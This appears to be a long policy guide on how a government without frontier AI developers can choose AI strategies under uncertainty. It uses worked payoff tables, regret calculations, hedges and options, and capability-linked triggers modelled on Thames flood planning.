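Leverage scores highest when the best models are valuable and hard to get, while adoption scores highest when AI improves fast and good models are cheap. On these figures, adoption beats both the national model and waiting in every column, so neither of them could be the best choice under any set of probabilities.

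To calculate regret, the ministry subtracts each figure in a column from the best figure in that column. With fast progress and a large gap, the best result is 9, from leverage. The mix gains 6, so its regret is 3. Waiting loses 5, so its regret is 14.

| Policy | Fast, large gap | Fast, small gap | Slow, large gap | Slow, small gap | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National model | 15 | 12 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
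| Adoption | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Leverage | 0 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Waiting | 14 | 14 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Mix | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The ministry chooses the mix under minimax regret, although the mix is not the outright best policy in any of the four scenarios. It would also choose the mix under maximin, because the mix gains at least $4 billion in every scenario, while adoption and leverage can each gain as little as $1 billion.

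The result of the minimum-standard rule depends on where the ministry sets the standard. If it needs at least $4 billion, the mix passes in all four scenarios, and adoption and leverage pass in two each. If it needs $5 billion, the mix and adoption pass in two each, so they tie. The ministry should base the standard on a real need, such as replacing the tax revenue it expects to lose, and set it before anyone sees the table.

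Comparing policies by expected value can give the opposite result. Suppose the ministry assigns the four scenarios probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, in column order.

- Adoption: 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.7
- Mix: 0.1 × 6 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.8

Adoption is better by $0.9 billion on average, so a ministry that trusts these probabilities should probably choose it. A ministry that doesn't trust them can choose the alternative and treat the $0.9 billion difference as an insurance premium for cutting its largest regret from $8 billion to $3 billion.

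The advisers can also calculate how far the probabilities would have to shift for the mix to overtake adoption. If they raise the chance of fast progress with a large gap and lower the chances of the other three scenarios in proportion, this happens at about 24 percent. As with the data center, they need to agree only on whether the chance is above that level.

### How an extra option can change the choice

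Suppose an adviser now proposes an all-in plan to rebuild every public service around AI at once. It would gain $20 billion if progress is fast and the gap is small, lose $10 billion if progress is fast and the gap is large, and lose $5 billion in each slow scenario.

The plan is a bad choice under minimax regret because its largest regret is $19 billion. But including it raises the best result in the second column from $10 billion to $20 billion, which adds $10 billion to every other policy's regret there. The largest regret is now $13 billion for the mix and $10 billion for adoption, so the ministry switches from the mix to adoption because of a plan it has rejected.

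This breaks a principle called Chernoff's condition. In an example from *Decisions Under Ignorance*, a University of Washington problem set, someone who would pick chocolate cake from a menu of chocolate cake, lemon cake and ice cream should still pick it when the ice cream runs out. The ministry would choose adoption from six options but not from the original five.

The switch has some merit, because if $20 billion really was available, a ministry that gained only $7 billion missed more than one that gained $10 billion. But it also means an optimistic adviser can influence the decision by proposing a plan that nobody will adopt. In this example, promising a gain of more than $15 billion is enough to cause the switch, and such promises are easy to make.

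To guard against this, the ministry can agree beforehand which options it would seriously consider, then remove each in turn to see whether the choice changes. Dominated options don't affect the choice, because they never raise the best figure in a column. The other three rules don't need this check, because a rejected option doesn't change how they rank the rest.

### Attempts to use these methods for AI policy

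The most developed attempt is *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma 2025), in which a RAND economist tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of simulated futures. His model separates automation that takes over tasks people now do from automation that improves tasks machines already do. He varied how fast each kind advances and how much tasks depend on each other, then compared the packages by income growth, inequality, regret and the share of futures in which each met its goals.

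All of the best policy packages strongly encouraged improvements to tasks that machines already do. Whether a government should also strongly encourage replacing people with machines depended mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads without help. The third step of robust decision-making should identify conditions like these, and a labor ministry could monitor them. The conditions for transformative growth were much narrower.

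The invented country could not simply copy these results. Sytsma's question comes from competition between the United States and China, and a government that buys its AI abroad would also need to test its policies against scenarios in which it loses access. The two kinds of automation are hard to tell apart in real companies, and Sytsma recommends developing better ways to measure them.

Others have tested policies through discussion. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a July 2026 workshop in Washington, D.C., where 46 people from AI companies, labor organizations, civil society and international bodies mapped two very different futures and looked for actions worth taking in 2026 under both. A workshop like this needs no model, and participants can raise objections that are hard to quantify. But two futures are a weak test, and participants may favor policies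 they already wanted.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends investments "that provide value across scenarios", including technical expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems. It also warns that many of these preparations may not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right. A payoff table can hide this problem. If the invented country needs four years to train evaluators, the columns for fast AI progress should count only benefits that come after those four years.

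The online essay *Rebooting AI Governance* proposed using the wider family of methods for AI policy, on the grounds that AI governance involves a system of people and technology. Few quantitative applications have been published.

### Objections and replies

**The choice depends on which scenarios are in the table.** Dominitz and Manski say the chosen action "can vary markedly" with the set of possible states, even when the policies, aims and decision rule stay the same. In the worked example, if the ministry deletes the scenario with fast progress and a large gap, perhaps because it thinks Washington would never withhold the best models from an ally, adoption's largest regret falls from 8 to 1, and adoption beats the mix.

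Dominitz and Manski warn against assuming more knowledge than anyone has, which leaves out possible states, and against disregarding credible information by including too many states. They offer no formula for how many states to include, so the people drawing up the table must decide. Calculating expected value does not avoid the problem, because officials can assign probabilities only to scenarios they have thought of.

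Searching for futures in which the preferred policy fails is a better defense. In an early climate study, Lempert and a colleague ran four policies through 1,611 futures and found that a carbon tax combined with technology subsidies was the most robust. They then used a search program to look for counterexamples among the uncertainties they had not yet explored. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found no plausible ones. A small ministry can ask a few skeptical colleagues to spend an afternoon looking for counterexamples to its own policy.

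**Worst cases get too much attention.** *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and the economy, calls maximin decisions "often too conservative". Puppe and Schlag (2006) discuss a related complaint, that maximin focuses on the scenario with the lowest payoffs, however low they are.

Suppose the ministry adds a war that cuts the country's internet cables. Every policy does badly, with a loss of $19 billion for waiting, $20 billion for the national model and $22 billion for each of the others. Under maximin the ministry would now choose to wait, because waiting loses a few billion dollars less in a disaster that AI policy can't prevent. Under minimax regret it would still choose the mix, whose regret in the war is only $3 billion.

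But minimax regret also doesn't account for how likely each scenario is. The scenario with fast progress and a large gap determines whether adoption or the mix ranks higher, whether its chance is 30 percent or 1 in 1,000. Officials should therefore check which scenario produces each policy's largest regret, and ask whether they would spend money to prepare for that scenario alone.

Comparing policies by their largest regret doesn't always favor caution, because delay can also produce large regrets. In the climate study, choosing a policy that was robust to uncertainty about the model led to faster cuts in emissions. In the invented country's table, the largest regret from waiting is $14 billion, almost as large as that from the national model.

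The most serious objection to testing AI policies this way is that nobody has a good model of AI's effects. Kalra and colleagues could use a model of a real water system and a record of river flows, but a ministry estimating the gains from AI adoption by 2031 is partly guessing. Running the guess through 1,000 futures does not make it more accurate. If all the futures share a false assumption, a policy can look robust because of it.

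The ministry can at least calculate how large the errors in its estimates would have to be to change its conclusion. In the worked example, the mix is certain to have the smallest worst-case regret if every figure in the table is off by less than $1 billion, which is a small margin for estimates of this kind. For the national model to match the mix, at least one figure would have to be off by $3 billion or more. The table is therefore stronger evidence against the national model than for choosing the mix over adoption.

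Helgeson argues, in a more general reply, that many of these methods mainly help structure a decision, by showing which states matter and which options deserve consideration, and that they often lack a clear rule for choosing. Structuring a decision this way is useful even when the numbers are poor. A ministry can learn that its plan fails if hospitals don't use the tools, even if it can't estimate the exact loss. But it should then present the result as a list of weaknesses, not as a calculated best policy.

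### What a small team can do in a spreadsheet

Two officials can do most of this in an ordinary spreadsheet. They put the policies in rows 2 to 6 and the scenarios in columns B to E of a sheet named Payoffs. On a second sheet, the formula `=MAX(Payoffs!B$2:B$6)-Payoffs!B2` gives the first regret, and they can copy it across the rest of the table. They can then use MAX to find each policy's largest regret, SUMPRODUCT to multiply payoffs by probabilities, and COUNTIF to count the scenarios in which each policy meets the standard.

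Next, the officials replace uncertain figures with ranges. Payoffs often move together because they share causes, so it is better to vary the causes than to give each payoff its own random error. These causes include how many staff use the tools, how far open-weight models lag and whether access ends. Each payoff should then be a formula that depends on these inputs. The officials can generate 1,000 rows, each with a different random combination of inputs, then sort them by payoff and see what the bad rows have in common. They should check a few rows by hand, especially if an AI model wrote the formulas.

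Suppose the mix costs $3 billion and would bring $7 billion of benefits with slow progress and a small gap, for the net gain of $4 billion shown in the table. Nearly all the benefits depend on staff using the tools. If use reaches only half the planned level, the benefits fall to $3.5 billion and the net gain to $0.5 billion. Below about 43 percent of the planned level, the mix loses money. When the officials sort the rows, they see that the mix fails when staff use of the tools is low.

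They then test a revision that adds $0.5 billion of training. If training raises use from 50 to 80 percent of the planned level, the benefits rise to $5.6 billion and the net gain to $2.1 billion. If staff would have used the tools fully anyway, the ministry has wasted $0.5 billion. The possible regret is $1.6 billion without the training and $0.5 billion with it, so the officials add the training to the mix and rerun the 1,000 rows.

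## Choosing what to do now and what to keep ready

The mix of adoption and leverage that did well in the invented country's payoff table consists of separate measures. The ministry can start training nurses this month. It could wait two years before paying for a second valve factory, and it may never have to support 50,000 unemployed office workers. Before it spends anything, it has to decide which measures cannot wait.

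### Four kinds of measure

Winter-Levy and his colleagues advise governments to look first for measures that help in many scenarios. When the right choice is unclear, they suggest keeping options open and hedging against the most dangerous futures. They also think a few big bets can bring large benefits. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, give similar advice to the United States, so the approach suits countries with frontier developers too.

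| Kind | What it does | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Useful in every scenario | Gains more than it costs, even if AI stalls | Does it still pay for itself in the scenario where it helps least? |
| Hedge | Limits the damage in an unwelcome scenario and costs money in the others | Is the yearly chance of the loss higher than the yearly cost divided by the loss prevented? |
| Option | Makes a later action possible without committing to it | Would the government see in time that it needed the action, and would it then act? |
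| Large bet | Commits a lot of money to a gain that comes only in some scenarios | How likely must those scenarios be for it to break even, and could the country bear the loss? |

Training hospital staff to use AI passes the first test because today's models already save doctors time. Keeping a second model tested and ready is a hedge. If that costs the hospitals $1 million a year and cuts the cost of a long outage from $36 million to $1.2 million, it is worth doing when the yearly chance of such an outage is above about 3 percent.

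A backup for the cloud services behind tax collection and bank payments would cost far more, perhaps $70 million a year, to guard against an event listed as unlikely in the register. But losing those services could cost $140 million a day, and moving to another host takes two years. If the backup prevented even $20 billion of that loss, it would be worth buying if the chance of losing the services were at least 0.35 percent a year. Officials who rank hedges by how likely the danger is would fund the hospital model and reject the cloud backup.

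A project can be an option or a bet, depending on how much the government commits. Spending $20 million to design a data center and apply for a grid connection gives it the option to build later, but it is betting on the project if it signs the whole $1 billion contract.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the decision whether to develop a natural area. Development destroys the area for good, but a government that holds off can still develop it later. If the government expects to learn more about what the area is worth, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even if the government doesn't mind risk.

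Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Under the usual textbook rule, a company should invest when the expected return exceeds the cost. Dixit and Pindyck showed that if the company can delay and cannot get its money back once it invests, the expected return should exceed the cost by at least the value of being able to wait.

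Suppose the invented country can build its second valve factory for $600 million. By 2029 it will know whether chipmakers' next machines use this kind of valve, and the ministry puts the chance that they will at 50 percent. The factory is worth $1.2 billion if they do and $200 million if they don't. If the government waits, it will build only if the machines use the valve, but the delay will lose it $300 million of sales. If it also spends $30 million now on land, designs and technicians, it can build faster and lose only $100 million of sales.

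| Illustrative results, in millions of dollars | Chipmakers use the valve | They don't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 600 | −400 | 100 |
| Wait until 2029 | 300 | 0 | 150 |
| Prepare now, decide in 2029 | 470 | −30 | 220 |

Building now is the worst of the three choices, even though it gains $100 million on average and so passes the textbook test. It becomes the best only if the chance of good news is above 74 percent.

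Waiting can also destroy value. The register shows that a foreign rival would need two years to expand. If the rival took all the orders in that time, a factory built later would earn nothing, so the government should build now or not at all. Waiting is wasteful too when no new information will arrive, or when the only way to learn is to take part. A hospital, for example, finds out whether its doctors will use an AI tool by giving it to some of them.

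Doing nothing can also be irreversible. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, points out that switching suppliers gets harder as data builds up inside a foreign company's systems and workers learn skills that fit only those systems. A ministry that puts off setting rules on data formats therefore commits itself by default, and Arrow and Fisher's reasoning then favors acting early.

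### Faster adoption

In *The Race Worth Winning*, a paper for the Foundation for American Innovation, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that governments without frontier AI developers can still compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their own administrations and economies. A post by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains why buyers of AI might gain so much. AI creates economic value only in combination with things like factories, manual labor, expertise and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If AI companies also compete on price, much of the gain will stay with their customers.

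Adopting AI requires little new equipment. Most of the cost is in training, reorganizing and supporting people who lose their jobs. In a June 2026 interview with Reed (2026), Leicht argued that governments should make labor markets more flexible. A country that protected every job might hold unemployment at 5 percent for a year or two, he said, until its companies lost out to foreign rivals and unemployment reached 15 percent. His numbers are illustrative, and the argument fits exporters much better than hospitals, which rarely lose business to foreign rivals. He would pay for the transition with corporate income tax, but that is a weak source of revenue if most of the profits go to American companies, as he and Ball expect.

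Adoption works best when good models are cheap and easy to get. Three months after the paper came out, Leicht (2026) made the best case against relying on adoption alone. In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects access to become scarce because developers fear misuse and copying, the American government will want a say, and computing power is short. A software company can sell one more license at almost no cost, but an AI company has to run each new customer's requests on chips it could use for someone else. Falling prices don't solve this, because they apply to last year's best model while this year's gets more expensive. Some governments already plan for scarce access. Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, told parliament in May not to assume early access to every frontier model, according to ORF Middle East.

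The objection applies only to uses that need a frontier model. Adoption is therefore useful in every scenario as long as the country has a tested substitute for each important use, since each successful project without one adds an entry to the exposure register.

### Leverage at supply-chain chokepoints

Winter-Levy and his colleagues think that controlling a chokepoint, a part of the AI supply chain that others cannot easily replace, is valuable in almost every future. They think it matters most in the futures where AI threatens these countries most, because Washington would then suffer too if it cut them off.

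Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends finding one or two such niches and giving the government power to block foreign takeovers. Its cautionary example is DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for more than $500 million. Chatham House now calls the sale a major strategic loss, though many people saw it at the time as a compliment to British AI.

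Neither a company's headquarters nor its factory is enough by itself to give the host government control over what the company supplies. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in it, but only one of those activities takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnam hosts four activities, while its own companies hold one position. The invented country has both the headquarters and the factory for its valves, but it would still need an export licensing law to withhold them. American export rules also cover some foreign equipment made with American technology, so the US government might claim authority over the valves' export too.

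Countries without a chokepoint could offer electricity. In the deal Leicht proposes in *Cut Off*, a country gives a developer cheap power and permits for a data center in return for guaranteed access to its models. If the developer broke its promise, the country would cut off the data center's electricity. The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) objects in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* that advocates of such deals would have Europe pay almost any price for models it may not need. Her objection is strong for a country that can run most of its services on an open-weight model.

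A bigger problem is that a threat works only on someone who is thinking about it. Leicht (2026) says in *The Moonshot* that the officials behind the June order did not seriously consider its effect on allies. No chokepoint would have deterred them, though one might have helped a country regain access sooner. Brookings also advises against using chokepoints as threats, because that would invite the confrontation these countries want to avoid.

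Leverage is mainly a hedge against a long, deliberate cut-off. Keeping an existing chokepoint is cheap and probably helps in nearly every future, as the Carnegie researchers say. Building a new one means betting on which part chipmakers will be short of in ten years, and the government could lose a lot of money if AI investment collapsed.

### National models and computing power

Sovereign AI means a state's effort to own or control some of the models, computing power or data it relies on. Few of its serious advocates want complete independence. Chatham House describes one approach that combines several foreign suppliers with national systems in a few critical areas such as defense. Japan, for example, rents American cloud services and pays for Japanese-language models for government use. Chatham House advises requiring suppliers' systems to work together, setting money aside and negotiating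 with alternative suppliers in advance. This approach requires skilled staff to connect incompatible systems, and it draws suspicion from both Washington and Beijing.

Even a well-funded national effort depends on foreign chips. Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors, is developing models for robots and factories. Its planned computing cluster needs about 27,500 Nvidia processors, according to Brookings. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues more broadly that rapid AI progress will frustrate attempts at autonomy, and that middle powers may fall further behind.

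Leicht's *Import Imperatives* adds a political objection to funding national developers. Those that trail the frontier fail slowly, so ministers who have funded one keep waiting another year instead of negotiating for access to frontier models. They may also make public offices use worse tools to keep the developer in business. A developer that did keep up could provoke Washington. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that an open model only four months behind would ruin the business of American companies that sell exclusive models.

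In *The Moonshot*, Leicht argues that developers just behind the frontier would be useless in the very crisis that is supposed to justify having them. If Washington restricts access to the best models, followers can't study and copy them, and if it doesn't, importing is cheaper. But this leaves out short or partial cut-offs, the only kind so far. During the June 2026 cut-off, a country with its own copy of a slightly older model could have kept working. Leicht had earlier suggested in *Import Imperatives* that European allies might keep a developer like Mistral as a joint fallback.

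A good, cheap hedge for the invented country is to download an open-weight model, run it on its own computers and practice switching to it. Training its own general-purpose model is a bet, and it did worse than the adoption policy in every scenario in the payoff table.

### Joint procurement

Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others combine their purchasing power. Each government would commit a fixed share of its spending in certain categories, such as telecommunications and robotics, and open those contracts to suppliers from the other members. Companies could borrow against guaranteed orders, and early use would give them data from real factories and hospitals. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, or 13.6 percent of the EU's GDP, while the public money behind the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" is at most €10 billion.

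The scheme is modeled on Airbus, which had a company responsible for delivery and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one party had to deliver. Brookings would limit the scheme to areas where buyers care who controls the system, because the group could not compete with China on price. China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

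This spending can still add costs even though it is already in the budget. If the invented country's government buys as much relative to GDP as the EU's public bodies do, it spends $68 billion a year. If it bought systems that would cost 1 percent of that, or $680 million, elsewhere, and paid 20 percent more for them, it would spend an extra $136 million a year. Leicht's warning about forcing offices to use inferior tools applies here too, though less to a power grid, where security may justify the extra cost.

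This strategy suits futures in which AI reaches factories gradually, because Noetra plans its main robotics model for around fiscal year 2030. World Trade Organization rules also limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, although they have security exceptions. Washington might object too. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that warned signatories of Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative, against joining "duplicative initiatives", but it could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

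A small buyer could use joint procurement as a hedge by joining for a few categories and limiting the extra price it will pay.

### A shared frontier project

Leicht estimates in *The Moonshot* that a group of democracies could build a frontier developer for about $500 billion over four years. He says his numbers could be far off but should be of the right order of magnitude.

| Item | Cost, in billions of dollars |
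|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, in secure data centers | 275–300 |
| Subsidies and payments to keep voters and host regions on side | 80 |
| Staff, including researchers hired from American developers | 65 |
| Buying the useful parts of existing companies such as Mistral | 25 |
| Rented computing power until the data centers open | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| American AI agents to help write the first model's code | 3 |

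The European Union, Canada and Australia would start the project, and Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later. Members would own shares in the developer, as governments did with Airbus. The project would need American chips, so the group would threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials if the US government blocked the sale. Leicht hopes that Nvidia, which needs those supplies and wants more customers, would then lobby for the project. If everything went well, the project might release a frontier model within two years.

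A $500 billion partnership to build frontier AI would be worth the money if the best models are decisive and the United States is unreliable. Otherwise, its members would have paid for something they could have rented. Leicht thinks a cheaper version that never reaches the frontier would not be worth building. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) also proposes a partnership, arguing that no mid-sized economy can catch up alone when the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power.

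Leicht doubts that any treasury would pay for the project. He argues that it has no clear customers, that members could accept American offers to leave, and that Washington could retaliate on trade or intelligence. He concludes that the project won't happen. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, admires the essay but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing.

Leicht has partly changed his mind. In *Import Imperatives*, written before the June order, he called an American cut-off a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporter's credibility, and told middle powers to import frontier AI. After the order he wrote that skeptics like himself had dismissed a frontier project too readily. He still prefers integration with the American supply chain and would turn to the project only if integration failed. Caffarra's *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026)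 reports that by October he had also become less doubtful about European industrial AI, though he still wanted it to run on American models.

He told Reed that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost. Suppose the group could learn within a year whether it needed the project. Starting now would cost $500 billion for certain, and waiting would cost $700 billion if the project proved necessary. On cost alone, waiting is better if the chance that the project proves unnecessary is above 29 percent. But waiting a year could also make the project impossible, since it relies on researchers bringing knowledge from American companies that are becoming more secretive.

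If the group had a combined GDP of $25 trillion and split the cost in proportion to GDP, the invented country would pay 2 percent, or $10 billion. That is a large bet for a country whose whole AI budget might be a third of that amount.

### Close alignment with the United States

Forethought's post advises middle powers against building frontier models. It assumes that American companies will probably develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the United States will need allies to stay ahead of China. The post recommends that allies provide diplomatic and military support and host data centers, and in return demand the same commercial access as American companies. They could also buy large stakes in AI developers. If Washington refused them access, the post says, they should be ready to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

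In case allies lose their economic and military weight anyway, the post also proposes that they press the United States to design superintelligence so that it refuses to help any country crush them. Its author concedes that this might require Washington to hand power to AI permanently, and that allies could hardly verify the design.

Aligning with the United States can be quick and cheap. Chatham House gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, which used its money and energy to obtain advanced models and large American investment. The strategy works if the United States leads in AI, needs its partners' help and keeps its promises. Chatham House warns that "Alignment is not a hedge: it is a bet", and advises governments to get access guarantees in writing and keep enough technical staff to be able to leave the arrangement.

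The threat to turn to China is the weakest part of Forethought's plan. The allies are offering loyalty, and that offer is worth less each time they mention the alternative. The plan is meant for places with influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan. The invented country's valves matter to chipmakers, but they would not change who wins a contest between superpowers. The country is already aligned through its cloud contracts and gets nothing in return. Negotiating written terms, such as 90 days' notice before a supplier withdraws a model, would take little effort and help in most scenarios, although a supplier could not keep that promise under an order like June's.

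### Radical optionality

*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that governments avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and quickly build the ability to regulate it well later. It assumes that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how, that AI will then need some government oversight, and that building the capacity for oversight takes years.

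They want governments to gather information first. Developers would publish some facts about their safety policies and report more sensitive information, such as safety test results, confidentially to a government office. Auditors would later check whether companies follow their own plans. The law would protect employees who report serious dangers even when nobody has broken a rule, and governments would share what they learned with close allies.

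Winter and Bullock argue that this would barely slow innovation, because the main cost falls on taxpayers. A proposed American reporting rule, later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months, and the companies did not object to the basic idea. Audits would be more burdensome, and whistleblower laws might lead to some frivolous lawsuits. They also recommend letting regulators update definitions. A vetoed California bill, for example, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on a model's final training run, excluding earlier experiments.

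Some argue that governments should spend almost without limit on preparing for possible AI futures, since even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify the cost. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, also favors policies that add options and work across many timelines. But the 5 percent argument doesn't help a finance ministry choose between two proposals that each have a 5 percent chance of helping. The argument is also weaker for a small country, whose preparations will affect its own hospitals far more than the course of AI.

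A reader of the shorter version that Bullock (2026) published in July replied that deciding when to use the capacity to act is a separate problem from building it, and a harder one. Bullock admits that he can't promise everyone will agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate, and that officials with new powers might use them too early. The essay mentions rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met, but it does not say what the conditions should be.

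A state without a frontier developer can use about half of the program. It can hire experts, keep a reserve of private specialists for emergencies, write definitions that a regulator can update, and share information with allies. It can test released models on its own tasks and in its own language, but it would usually need an invitation to test models before release.

Reporting duties are harder. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that even the EU can learn much less than the US government about the best models, because most of their developers are American. A developer might leave a market of 10 million people rather than comply. The invented country can instead require its own hospitals and banks to report AI failures, and use its contracts to require suppliers to disclose incidents. Whistleblower protection would cover staff at those hospitals and banks, but hardly anyone who trains frontier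 models. Rules on securing model weights matter only if the country hosts them, though good security could persuade a developer to host its weights there.

### A sample portfolio

The mix in the payoff table cost $3 billion over five years, and the extra training added $0.5 billion. That is $700 million a year, or 0.14 percent of GDP. The ministry could divide it like this, with all figures illustrative:

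| Measure | Kind | Share of $3.5 billion | Scenario that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and AI tools for hospitals, public offices and small companies | Useful in every scenario | 40% | All five, though it gains least in Shut Out |
| A unit of about 100 people to test models, collect incident reports and negotiate contracts | Useful in every scenario | 3% | All five |
| Open-weight substitutes on state-run computers, with regular practice in switching | Hedge | 4% | Shut Out |
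| Backup hosting for tax collection and bank payments | Hedge | 10% | An extreme form of Shut Out |
| Retraining courses that can expand quickly | Option | 5% | Lost Clients |
| Land, designs and technicians for the valve factory | Option | 0.9% | Shut Out |
| Data center design and grid application | Option | 0.6% | Good Years |
| The valve factory itself, if chipmakers choose the valve | Large bet | 17.1% | Shut Out |
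| Reserve | Option | 19.4% | Lost Clients or Good Years |

This plan spends less on leverage than an even split would, because the country has only one chokepoint to invest in. The open-weight substitutes cost $28 million a year. If a long cut-off would otherwise cost $400 million across all public services, the substitutes are worth buying when the chance of such a cut-off is above 7 percent a year. Washington has already restricted foreign access once, so that threshold doesn't seem hard to meet.

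The government funds neither a national model nor a stake in a frontier project. The pension reserve keeps its AI shares, which hedge against the Lost Clients scenario without needing any budget.

The reserve looks like idle money, and the finance ministry will want it back every year. It holds $680 million, less than the $1 billion needed to pay benefits to 50,000 unemployed workers for a year. If chipmakers choose a different valve in 2029, the $600 million for the factory goes into the reserve, which could then pay those benefits for about fifteen months.

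## Writing triggers tied to AI capabilities

The hypothetical country's portfolio holds $680 million in reserve, and the ministry has to decide now what would make it spend that money. A trigger is a rule, agreed in advance, that starts a specific action when an indicator passes a threshold. A promise to "review the strategy if AI advances significantly" is not a trigger, because nobody has said what counts as significant, who will notice, or what will happen next.

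### The seven parts of a trigger

A usable trigger has seven parts. For retraining office workers whose foreign clients replace them with AI, they might look like this (all figures are illustrative):

- **Indicator:** the number of jobs in companies that serve foreign clients.
- **Threshold:** 3 percent fewer jobs than a year earlier.
- **Measuring body:** the tax office, which counts the jobs from payroll records every month.
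- **Action:** open 10,000 retraining places.
- **Authority and money:** a law that lets the labor minister open the places without a new vote, and $200 million set aside to pay for them.
- **Lead time:** four months between the minister's order and the first classes.
- **Condition for standing down:** no new places once the number of jobs has held steady for a year. People already enrolled finish their courses.

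In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, almost every body that evaluates AI lacks the power to act on its findings. If one reported that a model had crossed a capability threshold, ministers would still have to find the legal authority and money to respond. Prohibitions in those jurisdictions also tend to apply only after harm has occurred, because they cover what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what an AI system can do.

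### Flood planning on the Thames

Flood planners developed trigger-based planning because defenses take so long to build that a government has to decide on them many years before it needs them. After the North Sea flood of 1953, Britain took 30 years to plan and build the Thames Barrier and related defenses, which protect London from storm surges. Sea levels will keep rising, but nobody knows how fast. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan therefore ties its measures to observed changes and treats their dates as estimates.

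*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (Ramsbottom and Reeder, 2008) sets out a procedure for setting triggers. Planners list what drives flood risk, such as climate change and aging walls, and choose indicators for each driver. They find the indicator value at which the present defenses stop being good enough, pick the next measure, and estimate how long it will take to plan and build. One indicator is how often the Thames Barrier closes. Above 70 closures a year it becomes less reliable, so the planners would raise the river walls upstream so that the Barrier could close less often.

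Ramsbottom and Reeder set the decision date by counting back from when higher walls would be needed. Suppose the Barrier closed 40 times a year and the number grew by 1.5 a year. It would reach 70 in 20 years. If raising the walls took 12 years, the government could wait 8 years before deciding. But if closures grew by 2.5 a year, they would reach 70 in 12 years, and the government would have to decide at once. Because the growth rate is uncertain, Ramsbottom and Reeder base the decision date on the early end of the forecast, not the middle.

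Planners can put several sequences of measures on one diagram, called an adaptation pathways map, which looks a little like a subway map. Each line is a measure and ends where that measure will no longer be enough, so the government must switch to another line before then. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, call the last safe moment to start the next measure a decision node. The map also shows which choices would close off later ones. On the Thames, for example, a new barrier is possible only if nobody has built on the land it needs.

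The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The first full update brought the deadline for raising the upstream walls forward by 15 years, to 2050, according to *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. It also raised the time needed to plan the downstream upgrades from 5 years to between 10 and 15. The agency must now choose by 2040, ten years earlier than planned, how to replace or upgrade the Barrier, to have the new or upgraded one working by 2070.

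### The Dutch version

The Netherlands uses pathways too, but without fixed thresholds. Its Delta Programme, which prepares the country for floods and drought, has a Signal Group of experts on climate, water and the economy. The group looks for trends and advises the program's commissioner every year, and the government reviews the whole plan every six years. When the group saw signs that sea-level rise might be accelerating, the minister responded in 2019 with a research program, according to the Delta Programme's *The approach*.

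Research was a sensible response to an uncertain signal. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest calling a signal strong if random variation would produce it less than 5 percent of the time, and weak if the figure is closer to 25 percent. A weak signal is enough to start studies and preparations, which cost little if the alarm is false. Large investments should usually wait for a strong signal, unless they take 20 or 30 years to build and finishing late would be disastrous.

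They also distinguish between indicators of outside change, such as global sea level, and indicators of how well the system performs, such as flood damage. Outside indicators usually change first. Damage figures change later and have many causes, but politicians find them more convincing. A government therefore needs both kinds.

Even good monitoring does not provide funding or finish projects. DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) reported that the commissioner said in September 2026 that the country must at least double its spending on water, from about 1 percent of GDP to 2 percent. He can recommend the increase, but he cannot pass the budget. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Concerns about freshwater* (2026) found that the first phase of measures to secure fresh water had cost €513 million, 40 percent more than planned. One measure ran five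 years late and another four, although the minister had regarded these measures as the easy ones.

### What survives when change takes months

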